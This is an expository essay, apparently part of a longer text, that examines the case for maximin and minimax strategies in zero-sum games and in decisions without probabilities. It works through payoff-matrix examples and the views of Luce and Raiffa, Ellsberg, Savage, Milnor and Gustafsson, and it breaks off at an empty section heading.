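The first two premises are mathematical. The third is the maximin rule itself, so the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts the rule. Suppose the row player thinks there is a 90% chance that the column player will choose left. Row 1 then has an expected payoff of 2.7, while the maximin mix still has an expected payoff of 1.5. Choosing the mix for its guarantee therefore lowers the expected payoff by 1.2, and premise 3 gives no reason to accept that loss.

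Luce and Raiffa would choose row 3, the maximin row of their five-row matrix, but they would not call someone who chose differently irrational. The opponent might also depart from the theory, in which case doing the same could be sensible. In their view, game theory is only conditionally normative, because it identifies the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff for players who want that guarantee.

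Luce and Raiffa quote Haywood, who compared military doctrine with game theory in the early 1950s. American commanders were supposed to plan around what the enemy could do, not what they thought it would do. Haywood's example is the Battle of the Bismarck Sea, in which General Kenney had to search for a Japanese convoy sailing from Rabaul to Lae. The convoy could pass north of the island of New Britain, where visibility was poor, or south of it, where the weather was clear. Kenney's staff estimated how many days of bombing each combination of search area and convoy route would allow.

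| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Search north | 2 | 2 |
| Search south | 1 | 3 |

Searching north has the higher row minimum, and the top-left entry is a saddle point. Kenney searched north, the convoy went north, and the Japanese suffered severe losses. But the example is weak evidence for planning around capabilities. The northern route was at least as good for the convoy wherever Kenney searched, so a commander guessing the enemy's intentions would probably have searched north too. Planning around capabilities differs from planning around intentions when the enemy's best choice depends on what the enemy expects.

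### Being found out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the real game with two altered versions. In one, the row player has to reveal a strategy before the column player chooses, and in the other the order is reversed. The real game should be worth at least as much to the row player as the first version and no more than the second. When the players reveal only their mixes, and not the results of the draws, both versions are worth the minimax value, so the real game should be worth that too.

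As advice to the row player, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whatever mix the row player chooses, the opponent will predict it, though not the result of the draw.
2. The opponent will then choose the column that gives the row player the least, because their interests are opposed.
3. Each mix will therefore earn exactly its guarantee, so the row player does best with the mix whose guarantee is highest.

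In this argument, the row player maximises the expected payoff given a belief about how the opponent will respond, so the argument doesn't assume that caution is a virtue. Unlike the guarantee argument, it relies on the game being zero-sum.

*Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a weaker assumption. The row player believes that the column player, whatever strategy they face, will have correct beliefs about the payoff of the strategy they use and will not use a strategy they believe to be worse than another. The column player may be wrong about strategies they don't use, but they know that the minimax strategy never gives away more than the value. If they were giving away more, they would know it and switch. So the row player cannot expect more than the value from any strategy, and the maximin strategy guarantees the value.

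The weaker assumption supports only a weaker conclusion, that the maximin strategy is at least as good as any other. Suppose the row player always chooses row 1 and believes the column player will respond by choosing a column with a fair coin toss. Row 1 then has an expected payoff of 1.5, the same as the maximin mix. This belief satisfies the assumption, because the column player may not realise that choosing right would hold row 1 to 0. The argument shows that row 1 is worse than the mix only if the opponent both predicts row 1 and finds the best reply.

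The row player can have good reason to play the maximin mix without being certain that the opponent will predict it, but a slight risk of prediction is not enough. Suppose again that the column player would normally choose left with probability 0.9, but that with probability r they have found out the row player's mix and will give the best reply to it. Always playing row 1 then earns an expected 2.7(1 − r), since an informed opponent answers it with right. The maximin mix earns an expected 1.5 whether or not the opponent is informed, so it is better than row 1 only if r is more than 4/9. Intermediate mixes never beat both, because the expected payoff changes at a constant rate as the probability of row 1 rises from 1/4 to 1.

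The risk that an opponent will discover a player's strategy is high when the players meet repeatedly, when a large organisation has to write its plans down, or when the opponent has spies. The argument from this risk is harder to defend for a single meeting between strangers. Luce and Raiffa give a reason to play maximin that does not depend on these circumstances. They argue that if a theory of rational play recommends a strategy to each player, knowing the theory should not give either player a reason to depart from it. The recommended strategies must then be best responses to each other, which in a zero-sum game makes them a maximin and a minimax strategy. But this is a requirement on theories, so a player can accept it and still choose another strategy if they doubt that the opponent has heard of the theory, or that any theory can recommend a single strategy for the game.

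Trying to outguess the opponent can backfire. In the five-row matrix, the column player might favor column 3 because its entries have the lowest total and it is the best reply to row 4, the row with the highest total. A row player who expects column 3 would choose row 2, which gives 8 against it. But a column player who anticipates this would choose column 1, and row 2 then gives 0. Luce and Raiffa note that such reasoning can go on until every action looks equally reasonable. The row player gains from departing from row 3 only by stopping at the right step, and needs some evidence about where the opponent will stop.

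### Best responses to the minimax strategy

The third argument has three premises: the opponent will play the minimax strategy, the maximin strategy is a best response to it, and a player should always choose a best response. The second premise follows from the minimax theorem, and the third is uncontroversial. The argument has two weaknesses.

One problem is that the argument does not single out the maximin strategy. By the support conditions, row 1 is as good a reply to the column player's half-and-half mix as the maximin mix is, so the argument supports both equally. This can also happen without randomising. In the five-row matrix, the argument excludes rows 1, 2 and 5 but not row 4, which does as well as row 3, the maximin row, against column 2 but guarantees only 2.

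The argument also depends on an assumption about the opponent. The column player would need a similar reason to use the minimax strategy, namely that it is a best response to the row player's maximin strategy. Each player's strategy then depends on an expectation about the other's, and neither expectation has an independent basis. In the two-row matrix, the row player's maximin mix gives the same expected payoff against every column, so the column player is also indifferent between the columns.

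Some game theorists avoid the first weakness by treating a mixed equilibrium as a description of beliefs. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger describe an equilibrium in conjectures, meaning the players' probabilities for each other's actions. The 1/4 is then the column player's probability that the row player will choose row 1. The row player need not randomize and may have picked a row for some private reason. This interpretation explains the equilibrium but offers no advice on how to play, because the column player's belief that row 1 has a 1/4 chance gives the row player no reason to choose it with that probability.

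The three arguments are stronger together than alone. Against an opponent who plays well, the row player loses nothing by using the maximin strategy, and it protects them if the opponent turns out to be better informed than expected. If the row player expects a worse opponent, the reasons to use it have to be the guaranteed payoff and the possibility that the opponent will find out their strategy.

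### Ellsberg's reluctant duelist

In "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist" (1956), Daniel Ellsberg denied that the minimax principle was the only rational way to play a two-person zero-sum game. He thought it suited a player who was in the game unwillingly and wanted only to lose as little as possible, but that someone who hoped to win would often find it too defensive.

Ellsberg's objection is also about what players can know. According to Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, the duelist has reason to depart from the theory because he doubts that his adversary will follow it. Ellsberg thought that uncertainty about what other players believe about oneself was almost universal. If so, the row player usually does not know whether the column player expects the maximin mix, expects something else or has no clear expectation. Zappia quotes the economist Douglas Bernheim, who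 in 1984 traced a small literature and a much larger oral tradition to Ellsberg's article. Both rejected the idea that rational players must play a Nash equilibrium.

The title may have come from a conversation. A comment signed by Vernon Smith under the blog post *On the Practical Uselessness of Minimax Prescriptions* says that Ellsberg asked a game theorist why anyone would play for a guaranteed zero when they could get zero by staying out. The game theorist replied that people cannot always choose not to play. Luce and Raiffa also assume explicitly that both players must play. This assumption deals with the question about staying out but not with the objection, because a player who has to take part may still have good reason to think that the opponent will choose left.

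*Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, by Casselman, also fails to answer Ellsberg's objection. It uses a game in which each player writes down heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if both write heads, loses 1 if both write tails, and otherwise gets 0. The row player should write heads and the column player tails, for a payoff of 0. Casselman mentions Ellsberg's complaint that such reasoning lacks excitement and finds the logic hard to fault. The logic is sound, but heads gives the row player a higher payoff than tails whatever the column player writes, so no beliefs about the opponent could justify writing tails. Ellsberg's objection matters in games such as the two-row matrix, where the best choice depends on what the opponent will do.

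A better reply is that Ellsberg's uncertainty applies to both sides. A row player who is unsure what the column player believes cannot rule out that the column player has anticipated a departure from the maximin mix. The payoff matrix alone gives the row player no evidence that the opponent will choose left more than half the time, and an opponent who understands the matrix has equally good reason to choose right. This defence fails once the row player has real evidence about the opponent, such as a record of earlier play. Luce and Raiffa leave the row player to decide how much security to give up, based on a judgement of the opponent that their mathematical model does not include.

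### Deriving the value from preferences and beliefs

Later authors have tried to derive the value from assumptions that do not mention the maximin rule. Hart and colleagues start from a person who ranks whole tables of outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's person ranks gambles. Most of their axioms are standard, such as that the ranking is complete and consistent, and that a table at least as good in every cell is at least as good overall. The new axiom has two parts.

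- If someone replaces two columns of the table, each with the same weighted average of the two, the row player is no worse off.
- If someone replaces two rows in this way, the row player is no better off.

The idea is that averaging reduces a player's influence over the result. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1990) write in an earlier version of the paper that control over strategies matters less when outcomes depend less on them. Since the players have opposed interests, the row player wants the column player to lose control and dislikes losing their own.

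The two-row matrix shows why this leads to the value. The plain average of the columns (3, 1) and (0, 2) is (1.5, 1.5). Replacing both columns with this average gives a table with 1.5 in every cell, so by the first part of the axiom the original game is worth at most 1.5 to the row player. Replacing both rows with an average that gives row 1 a weight of 1/4 and row 2 a weight of 3/4 also gives 1.5 in every cell, so by the second part the game is worth at least 1.5. The row player must therefore be indifferent between playing the game and receiving 1.5 for certain. Hart and colleagues prove that a person's ranking satisfies all the axioms exactly when it ranks every table by its value.

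The axiom depends on an assumption about the opponent. A row player who is confident that the column player will choose left would rather play the original game, where row 1 pays 3 against left, than receive 1.5. The first part of the axiom rules out this preference, so someone who shares Ellsberg's doubts has no reason to accept the axiom. Hart and colleagues also acknowledge that they have justified evaluating games by their value but have not shown that rationality implies playing maximin strategies. A person could value the two-row game at exactly 1.5 and still choose row 1 when playing it.

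Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, combine a game with the players' beliefs about each other and ask what payoff a player can rationally expect. They assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both players are rational, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on. They also assume a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs come from one shared probability distribution and differ only because the players have different private information. Under these assumptions, the only payoff the row player can rationally expect in a two-person zero-sum game is the game's value.

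1. A rational row player expects at least the value, whatever their private information, because the maximin strategy is available.
2. A rational column player likewise expects to lose at most the value.
3. Under a common prior, the row player's expected gain, averaged over everything they might privately know, equals the column player's expected loss averaged in the same way. Both are the average payoff under the shared distribution.
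4. This average is at least the value and at most the value, so it equals the value. Since the row player never expects less than the value, they cannot ever expect more without pushing the average up.

This argument depends mostly on the common prior. Suppose the row player gives left a probability of 0.9 and plays row 1, expecting to win 2.7, while the column player gives row 2 a probability of 0.9 and plays left, expecting to lose 1.2. Both choices are rational given the players' beliefs. They are also consistent with common knowledge of rationality, because every action in this matrix is a best response to some action of the other player. Only the common prior rules them out, since one distribution cannot produce both expectations.

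Hellman (2013), in *Weakly rational expectations*, shows that the result holds under much weaker assumptions about rationality. A player may give some probability to the opponent being irrational. Instead of a full common prior, his version requires a distribution over pairs of actions that matches each player's beliefs on average, with both players acting rationally in every situation to which the distribution gives positive probability. This is enough for step 3, because the average payoff depends only on the probabilities of the action pairs. Hellman considers the common prior a demanding assumption, partly because small changes in beliefs can destroy it. His weaker condition still requires the players to agree on average about what happens, so it does not cover a row player who thinks they understand the opponent better than the opponent understands them.

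These results concern what a player should expect and give little guidance on what to play. A row player who thinks left and right equally likely still has no reason to prefer one row or mix to another. The assumptions do limit the shared distribution. In the two-row matrix, it must give row 1 a probability of 1/8 with each column and row 2 a probability of 3/8 with each column. Row 1 therefore has a total probability of 1/4, as in the maximin mix, even if the row player never randomises. In an earlier working paper, *When all is said and done, how should you play*, Aumann and Dreze (2005) wrote that even where a game has a unique Nash equilibrium, it is not at all clear that the players should play it or expect its payoff.

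Christoph Kuzmics (2017) showed that a player who follows the maximin rule and may randomise always acts as if maximising expected utility under some belief. The minimax theorem supplies this belief, which is the opponent's minimax strategy. Critics therefore can't use a single choice to show that the maximin player is inconsistent. The belief is peculiar, though, because it depends on the payoffs. If the 3 in the two-row matrix becomes 5, the implied probability of left falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability of row 1 in the maximin mix falls from 1/4 to 1/6. The change in belief is reasonable if the column player knows the payoffs and now has more to lose from left, but it has no basis if the column player doesn't know them.

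### Obeying the coin

Suppose the row player accepts the maximin mix, draws at random, and gets row 1. Luce and Raiffa divide the process into three moments: the player sets up a spinner, spins it, and later plays the action it landed on. Before the spin, the guarantee is 1.5. After it, the player holds row 1, which guarantees only 0, while row 2 would guarantee 1. A player who cares only about guarantees would be tempted to switch. But a player who always switches is playing row 2 every time, so their guarantee before the spin was only 1.

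Choosing a row with a spinner keeps the opponent from knowing which row is coming, and a player who habitually overrules the spinner loses that protection. This is the usual reply to critics who say that the spin is irrelevant and that the player should compare the rows on their merits. They argue that a player who is free to ignore the spinner seems at least as well off as one who has to obey it, since the free player can always obey.

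The comparison after the spin also contains a mistake. Row 1's guarantee of 0 assumes that the column player chooses right, and row 2's guarantee of 1 assumes that the column player chooses left. The column player makes one choice without knowing the result of the spin, so the two worst cases cannot both occur. A row player who thinks left and right equally likely is indifferent between the rows after the spin and has no reason to switch. That player's only reason to obey the spin is the danger of being predictable. Aumann and Maschler (1972) found a harder conflict between planning ahead and choosing later, in a game with more than one matrix.

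Luce and Raiffa report that some authors think secrecy does not fully justify randomising, because the theory recommends it even when the other side takes no interest in what the player does. The opponent may not know the payoffs, or may be nature. These authors also defend randomising on the grounds that people sometimes do better by restricting their own choices. For example, someone starting a diet may bet a friend that they will keep to it, so that they cannot change their mind when they see an ice-cream sundae. Others find this argument spurious and think secrecy is the only good reason to randomise, so they would not do it where nobody is trying to predict the choice, as in many statistical problems.

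The person who chooses the mix and the person who carries out the result may also judge the mix differently. In one of Luce and Raiffa's examples, a strategist chooses a mix of tactics for fighter pilots, and a briefing officer privately draws one for each pilot. The mix may be excellent for the air force and the draw very bad for a pilot who is the officer's friend. In the other, a commander has to explain a ruinous decision to a congressional investigation and can say only that it was made by rolling dice. A commander who wins a brilliant victory would be equally unwise to admit that the plan came from a coin toss. Luce and Raiffa think it unfortunate that people so often judge strategists by the outcome rather than by whether the gamble was a good one.

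## When a single low payoff decides the choice

The arguments for the maximin strategy are strongest when the opponent wants the row player to do badly. Luce and Raiffa use a small matrix to show how much payoff the row player can give up by following the rule when there may be no such opponent.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 |

Row 1 gives 0 in column 1 and 100 in column 2, while row 2 gives 1 in both. The row minimums are 0 and 1, so the maximin rule selects row 2. Randomising does not help. If the row player chooses row 1 with probability p, the expected payoff against column 1 is 1 − p, so any chance of playing row 1 lowers the guarantee. The rule still selects row 2 if each 1 becomes 0.00001 and the 100 becomes a million.

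In a zero-sum game, the maximin choice, row 2, is the right one. If the row player chooses row 1, the column player loses 0 with column 1 and 100 with column 2. If the row player chooses row 2, the column player loses 1 either way. A column player who understands the matrix will therefore choose column 1, and the row player's best response is row 2. The possible payoff of 100 is no reason to choose row 1, because the column player can be expected to avoid it.

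When the column is set by nature, or by a player who doesn't care what the row player gets, there is no reason to expect column 2 to be avoided. The row player's choice should then depend on how likely each column is. Row 1 has the higher expected payoff unless column 1 has a probability above 0.99, or above 0.99999999999 with the extreme figures. A row player who follows the rule acts as if they were that sure of column 1, even if they know nothing about how likely it is.

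In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, Schwarz describes two people who find a discarded plastic bag in a park and don't know what is in it. One offers the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case the second person must pay a penny. Under the maximin rule, the second person should refuse. Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign even vague probabilities, and thinks examples like this explain why people need them.

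### Rows with the same minimum

The rule also ties the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), unless the player removes weakly dominated rows first.

Another repair is to compare the next-worst payoffs when the minima are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. This rule, called leximin, also selects (0, 1) over (0, 0), and it can rank rows when neither dominates the other. For example, it ranks (0, 5) above (3, 0) because 5 is more than 3. But if column 1 is split into two identical columns, the rows become (0, 0, 5) and (3, 3, 0). The second-worst payoffs are now 0 and 3, so the ranking reverses. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, discusses this dependence on how finely one divides the columns, which also affects other rules.

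Both repairs have another drawback. Maximin prefers a row with payoff 1/n in both columns to the row (0, 1) for every n, because its minimum is higher. As n grows, the preferred row approaches (0, 0), which (0, 1) weakly dominates. Luce and Raiffa conclude that a rule that follows maximin whenever the minima differ cannot both respect weak dominance and be continuous. Neither repair helps with the original matrix, because neither (0, 100) nor (1, 1) dominates the other.

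### Adding a constant to a column

Suppose someone subtracts 100 from both entries in column 2 of the original matrix.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | −99 | −99 |

The rule now selects row 1, although row 2 is still better by 1 in column 1 and row 1 is still better by 99 in column 2. The subtraction works like a fine that the row player pays whenever column 2 occurs, whichever row they chose. If the payoffs do not affect which column occurs, the fine gives the row player no reason to change rows. Row 2 has the higher expected payoff when the probability of column 1 is above 0.99, both before and after the subtraction.

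In a zero-sum game the fine goes to the column player, who now has a reason to choose column 2 because it gives the row player 0 or −99, while column 1 gives them 0 or 1. The row player's best response to column 2 is row 1, and the value of the game falls from 1 to 0. The maximin choice changes because the opponent's incentives have changed, so the rule's sensitivity to constants added to a column is desirable in this setting.

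The same thing happens with mixed strategies. In the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), the row player's optimal mix gives row 1 a probability of 1/4, and the column player's optimal mix is half and half. Adding 0.5 to both entries in the right-hand column raises the probability of row 1 to 3/8 but leaves the column player's mix unchanged. The column player's mix must make the two rows equally good for the row player, so it depends only on the differences between the rows. The row player's mix must make the two columns equally good for the opponent, so adding a constant to one column changes it. A player facing nature who moves from 1/4 to 3/8 is responding to an incentive that nature does not have.

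The consequences can be serious in statistics. Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, discusses an example from Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann in which a coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads. A person watches n tosses, then names a number g between 0 and 1. They pay a fine of (1 − g)² if the next toss is heads and g² if it is tails. The expected fine is

(g − p)² + p(1 − p).

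A person who applies the worst-case rule to the fine will always name 1/2, even after a thousand heads in a row. The fine for naming 1/2 is exactly 1/4 for every coin, and if the coin is fair, no other number has a lower expected fine.

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the coin, so it is a column constant. If the person leaves it out and applies the worst-case rule to (g − p)² alone, the best strategy uses the tosses. After n tosses its highest expected loss is 1/(4(1 + √n)²), or about 0.002 when n = 100. Always naming 1/2 gives a loss of 1/4 on this measure if the coin always lands the same way. Savage calls it absurd to ignore the tosses, but he thinks this objection applies only to the version of the rule that keeps the constant.

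### Rubin's axiom

The statistician Herman Rubin proposed an axiom that shows what is wrong with this sensitivity to a single low payoff. Suppose the player must choose a row before a chance device selects one of two matrices. The first is an ordinary decision problem. In the second, the payoff depends only on the column, so the choice of row makes no difference. Under Rubin's axiom, the player should choose the same row as if they were certain to face the first matrix. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, follow the statistician Herman Chernoff in interpreting the second matrix as inevitable risk.

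The axiom implies that adding a constant to a column never matters. Let A be any matrix, and let A* be A with a constant added to each column.

1. Mix A, at even chances, with a matrix in which every row consists of those constants. Each entry is then half the entry of A plus half the constant.
2. Mix A*, at even chances, with a matrix of zeros. Each entry is then half the entry of A*, which is the same number as in step 1.
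3. By the axiom, the first mixture has the same best rows as A and the second has the same best rows as A*. Since the two mixtures are identical, A and A* have the same best rows.

Maximin violates the independence axiom. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between the matrix with rows (0, 100) and (1, 1) and a matrix that pays 0 in column 1 and −100 in column 2 whichever row the player chooses. Before the toss, the rows have expected payoffs (0, 0) and (0.5, −49.5), so maximin selects row 1. If the player chose after the coin had selected the first matrix, maximin would select row 2, even though the choice of row affects the payoff only in that matrix.

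Luce and Raiffa give three arguments against the axiom and reply to each. One argument is that the axiom is not intuitive enough to be a basic requirement, and they answer that this is a matter of taste.

Another argument is that a mildly pessimistic person may reasonably treat the worse column as slightly more likely, without caring only about the worst case. With rows (−9, −1) and (−10, 0), column 1 is the worse one, so such a person leans towards row 1, which pays more there. If this matrix is mixed, at even chances, with one that pays 100 in column 1 and 0 in column 2, the rows become (45.5, −0.5) and (45, 0). Column 2 is now the worse one, so the same person leans towards row 2, which violates the axiom. Luce and Raiffa reply that this reasoning would also lead someone to choose (100, 0) over (500, −0.01), which seems wrong. They suspect that most people would find cases like the mixed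 matrix hard to decide and, once they knew of the axiom, would accept it as a way of deciding them.

The last argument is that the axiom makes randomising unnecessary. Together with two other plausible axioms, it implies that if a mix of two rows is a best choice, so is each row. Some people find that absurd. Luce and Raiffa reply that many reasonable rules have this property, and that the case for randomising is weak when nobody is trying to predict the choice. Chernoff suggested that statisticians need to randomise only because they have to oversimplify their problems.

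Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961) posed a more lasting challenge. Ellsberg noted that Rubin's axiom corresponds closely to Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a choice between two actions should not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. He then described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is yellow, many people choose red. Given a choice between $100 if it is red or black and $100 if it is yellow or black, many choose yellow or black. The second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 added to both bets whenever the ball is black, so people who make both choices are swayed by a column constant.

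No single set of probabilities explains both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than yellow and the second requires the opposite. Comparing the worst cases over the possible contents of the urn does explain them. Red has a chance of 1/3 whatever the urn contains, while yellow may have no chance at all. Yellow or black always has a chance of 2/3, while red or black may have only 1/3. Ellsberg thought that otherwise reasonable people would make such choices even after reflecting on the axioms. If he is right, sensitivity to column constants is not always a mistake, even against nature. However, the example doesn't support refusing the million pounds, because people in it are being cautious about a chance that could be anywhere between 0 and 2/3.

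### Three rival rules

By the early 1950s there were three well-known alternatives for a player who has no probabilities for the columns.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each row by a weighted average of its lowest and highest payoffs, where the weight on the lowest payoff is the player's degree of pessimism. With a weight of 1, the rule is maximin. In the matrix with rows (0, 100) and (1, 1), Hurwicz's rule selects row 1 for any weight below 0.99.

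Savage's minimax regret rule selects the row whose largest regret is smallest, where an entry's regret is its shortfall from the best entry in its column. Sinn (1980) also credits the rule to Jürg Niehans (1948). Row 1 has regrets of 1 and 0, and row 2 has regrets of 0 and 99, so the rule selects row 1. If the player may randomise, the best mix under this rule plays row 1 with probability 0.99.

**Equal probabilities.** The player treats all the columns as equally likely and maximises the expected payoff, which is 50 for row 1 and 1 for row 2. The idea goes back to Jacob Bernoulli, but the rule is usually named after Laplace.

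All three avoid the original problem unless the player is extremely pessimistic, but each has a failing of its own.

Hurwicz's rule can score a coin toss between two equally ranked rows lower than either row. Take the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). With a weight of 1/4 on the lowest payoff and 3/4 on the highest, each row scores 3/4. A fair coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 1/2 in both columns, so it scores 1/2, although it only selects one of the two rows. Hurwicz could reply that an optimist enjoys looking forward to the 1 in either row and that the coin toss reduces this pleasure, but Luce and Raiffa find this reply weak.

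Hurwicz's rule uses only the lowest and highest payoffs in each row. Suppose a matrix has 100 columns, and one row pays 0 in the first column and 1 in the rest, while another pays 1 in the first and 0 in the rest. Hurwicz's rule and maximin both rank the two rows as equal. Hurwicz would defend the tie, because a player who knows nothing about the columns cannot say that the other 99 together are more likely than the first.

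Under minimax regret, an option that the player does not take can change the choice between the others.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Largest regret, rows 1 and 2 only | Largest regret, all three rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 | | 9 |

With only the first two rows, the rule selects row 1. Adding row 3 raises the best entry in column 1 from 5 to 10, which increases row 1's regret in that column, and the rule now selects row 2. Savage compares this to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". Comparing rows only in pairs does not help, because row 1 then beats row 2, row 2 beats row 3, and row 3 beats row 1.

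New options can give a good reason to change one's mind when they carry information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak. The waiter then mentions that there are also snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both but switches to steak, since a kitchen that offers such dishes probably cooks a good steak. In the table above, adding row 3 gives no information about which column is the true one.

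Under the minimax regret rule, as under maximin, a single column can decide the choice. In the coin problem, the rule's estimate of p is the observed share of heads moved slightly towards 1/2. Savage showed that after 100,000 tosses this estimate is less than 1% better than the observed share when p is 1/2, and worse once p is more than about 0.04 from 1/2. He concluded that the rule is at best a rule of thumb.

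The rule that treats all columns as equally likely can change its choice when the possibilities are listed differently. Gustafsson gives an example with rows (8, 2) and (1, 7), which have averages of 5 and 4, so the rule selects row 1. Splitting column 2 into two cases with the same payoffs gives (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), which have averages of 4 and 5, so the rule selects row 2. Luce and Raiffa make the same point with an organism whose possible behavior can be listed as staying still or moving, or as staying still, moving left or moving right. A defender can say that the cases are not equally likely under both descriptions, but then has to explain which description is right.

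### The axioms of Milnor and Chernoff

Milnor (1951) studied the formal properties of such rules in *Games Against Nature*. The table below gives the ten conditions as Luce and Raiffa report them, and an eleventh, weak dominance, from Gustafsson.

| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule ranks all rows, without cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
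| The labels of rows and columns do not matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A row that is better in every column ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rankings do not reverse in the limit (continuity) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The zero and unit of the utility scale do not matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a weakly dominated row does not reorder the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding any row does not reorder the others | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
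| Adding a constant to a column does not matter | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicating a column does not matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A coin toss between two equally good rows is at least as good as either | Yes | No, unless it is maximin | Yes | Yes |
| A row that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher | No | No | No | Yes |

Milnor also proved that certain groups of these conditions single out one rule. Equal probabilities is the only rule that ranks all rows, ignores labels, respects dominance in every column, and is unaffected by added rows and column constants. If continuity, duplication and the coin toss replace the condition on column constants, maximin is the only rule that meets them all. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether a duplicated column or a column constant should affect the decision.

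Chernoff asked only which rows are best, without ranking the rest. His axioms include Rubin's, a version of the coin-toss condition, weak dominance, and a restriction on how added rows may affect the choice. Any rule that satisfies them selects only rows that maximise the expected payoff under one set of probabilities for the columns, which stays the same whichever rows are available. If the labels of the columns do not matter, these probabilities must be equal. Someone who accepts the axioms but declines to assign probabilities is in effect still using some. Savage similarly held that a consistent ranking which respects the sure-thing principle practically defines a person's probabilities.

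Defenders of maximin reply that equal probabilities do not describe ignorance. If three of four columns are identical, a player who treats all four as equally likely assumes that the result those three share is three times as likely as the result of the fourth. The defenders argue that a completely ignorant player could not know that one result was more likely than the other. Luce and Raiffa add that these defenders would admit that people are almost never completely ignorant.

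Each condition that Milnor's proof uses to single out maximin seems harmless on its own, but together they require choosing (1, 1) over (0, 100).

1. Duplicate column 1 until there are 127 copies of it, which makes 128 columns with column 2. Row 1 now has 127 zeros and a single 100, and row 2 has 1 everywhere. Duplication does not affect the ranking.
2. Add 127 more rows, each with a single 100 in a different column and zeros elsewhere. The ranking of the old rows stays the same. Since labels do not matter, all 128 rows of this kind are equally good.
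3. Toss a coin between two of these rows. The result is an expected 50 in two columns and 0 elsewhere, and by the coin-toss condition it is at least as good as either row. A coin toss between two such mixtures gives 25 in four columns. After seven rounds, the mixture gives 100/128, about 0.78, in every column.
4. Row 2 is better than this mixture in every column, so it is better than row 1.

Anyone who thinks the two original columns are about equally likely should object to the first two steps. Step 1 turns column 1 into 127 columns, and step 2 treats each of them as interchangeable with column 2.

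Step 2 also assumes that a payoff of 100 is possible in every column. Puppe and Schlag show what happens without this assumption. Suppose a firm can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom, and has to choose between the rows (0, 20) and (1, 10). Maximin selects the second row because it earns more in a recession. But the two columns have no possible payoff in common, so the condition on labels cannot be applied between them. Milnor's conditions for maximin then equally allow a rule that ignores the recession and selects the first row. If the ranges of possible payoffs overlap, maximin becomes the only rule again once we add a weak form of Rubin's axiom, in which the inevitable payoff is the same in every column.

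### Binmore and Gustafsson

In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore considers the duplication condition indispensable and rejects assigning equal probabilities to the columns because doing so violates it. He asks why, if we know nothing about the columns, we should treat two copies of a column as separate and equally likely possibilities. Gustafsson replies with a four-step proof that any plausible rule has the same problem.

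1. The rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good, because one is the other with the columns exchanged.
2. Split column 2 into two identical columns. If this makes no difference, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are equally good.
3. Add the row (2, 2, 1). It is as good as (1, 2, 2), because one is the other with the first and last columns exchanged. If added rows do not affect earlier comparisons, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are still equally good.
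4. It follows that (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) are equally good. But the second is never worse than the first and is better in column 2.

So every rule must violate at least one condition. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule violate weak dominance, and minimax regret violates both weak dominance and the condition on added rows. Leximin and the equal-probabilities rule are sensitive to duplication. The protective criterion, a refinement of maximin, violates transitivity because it can rank one row at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, without ranking the first at least as good as the third. The 2020 blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* independently derives the same conflict with weak dominance from Hurwicz's own axioms.

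Gustafsson prefers to give up duplication, provided there is a principled way to count the columns. Merging identical columns before averaging is not enough, as Luce and Raiffa had already seen. With the rows (5, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3), merging the last two columns gives averages of 2.5 and 1.5, so the first row is better. Adding the row (0, 0, 1) makes the last two columns different, so they can no longer be merged. The averages of the original rows become 5/3 and 2, and the second row is better. Gustafsson therefore suggests distinguishing two columns whenever some possible option, available or not, would have different outcomes in them. He admits that this would probably increase the number of columns enormously.

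Schwarz thinks the suggestion would give terrible advice, for example to someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can bet £1 on whether the next one is black. There are many more ways for a raven to be another colour, so counting each way as equally likely favours betting against black. A better version would treat two possibilities as equally likely only if the evidence is neutral between them. But a player who can do that is no longer choosing without probabilities. Schwarz also notes that philosophers have disputed several of the other conditions. Lara Buchak has argued that risk-averse people need not respect weak dominance, and Amartya Sen has argued that polite people may let an added option change their choice.

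### When the player knows something

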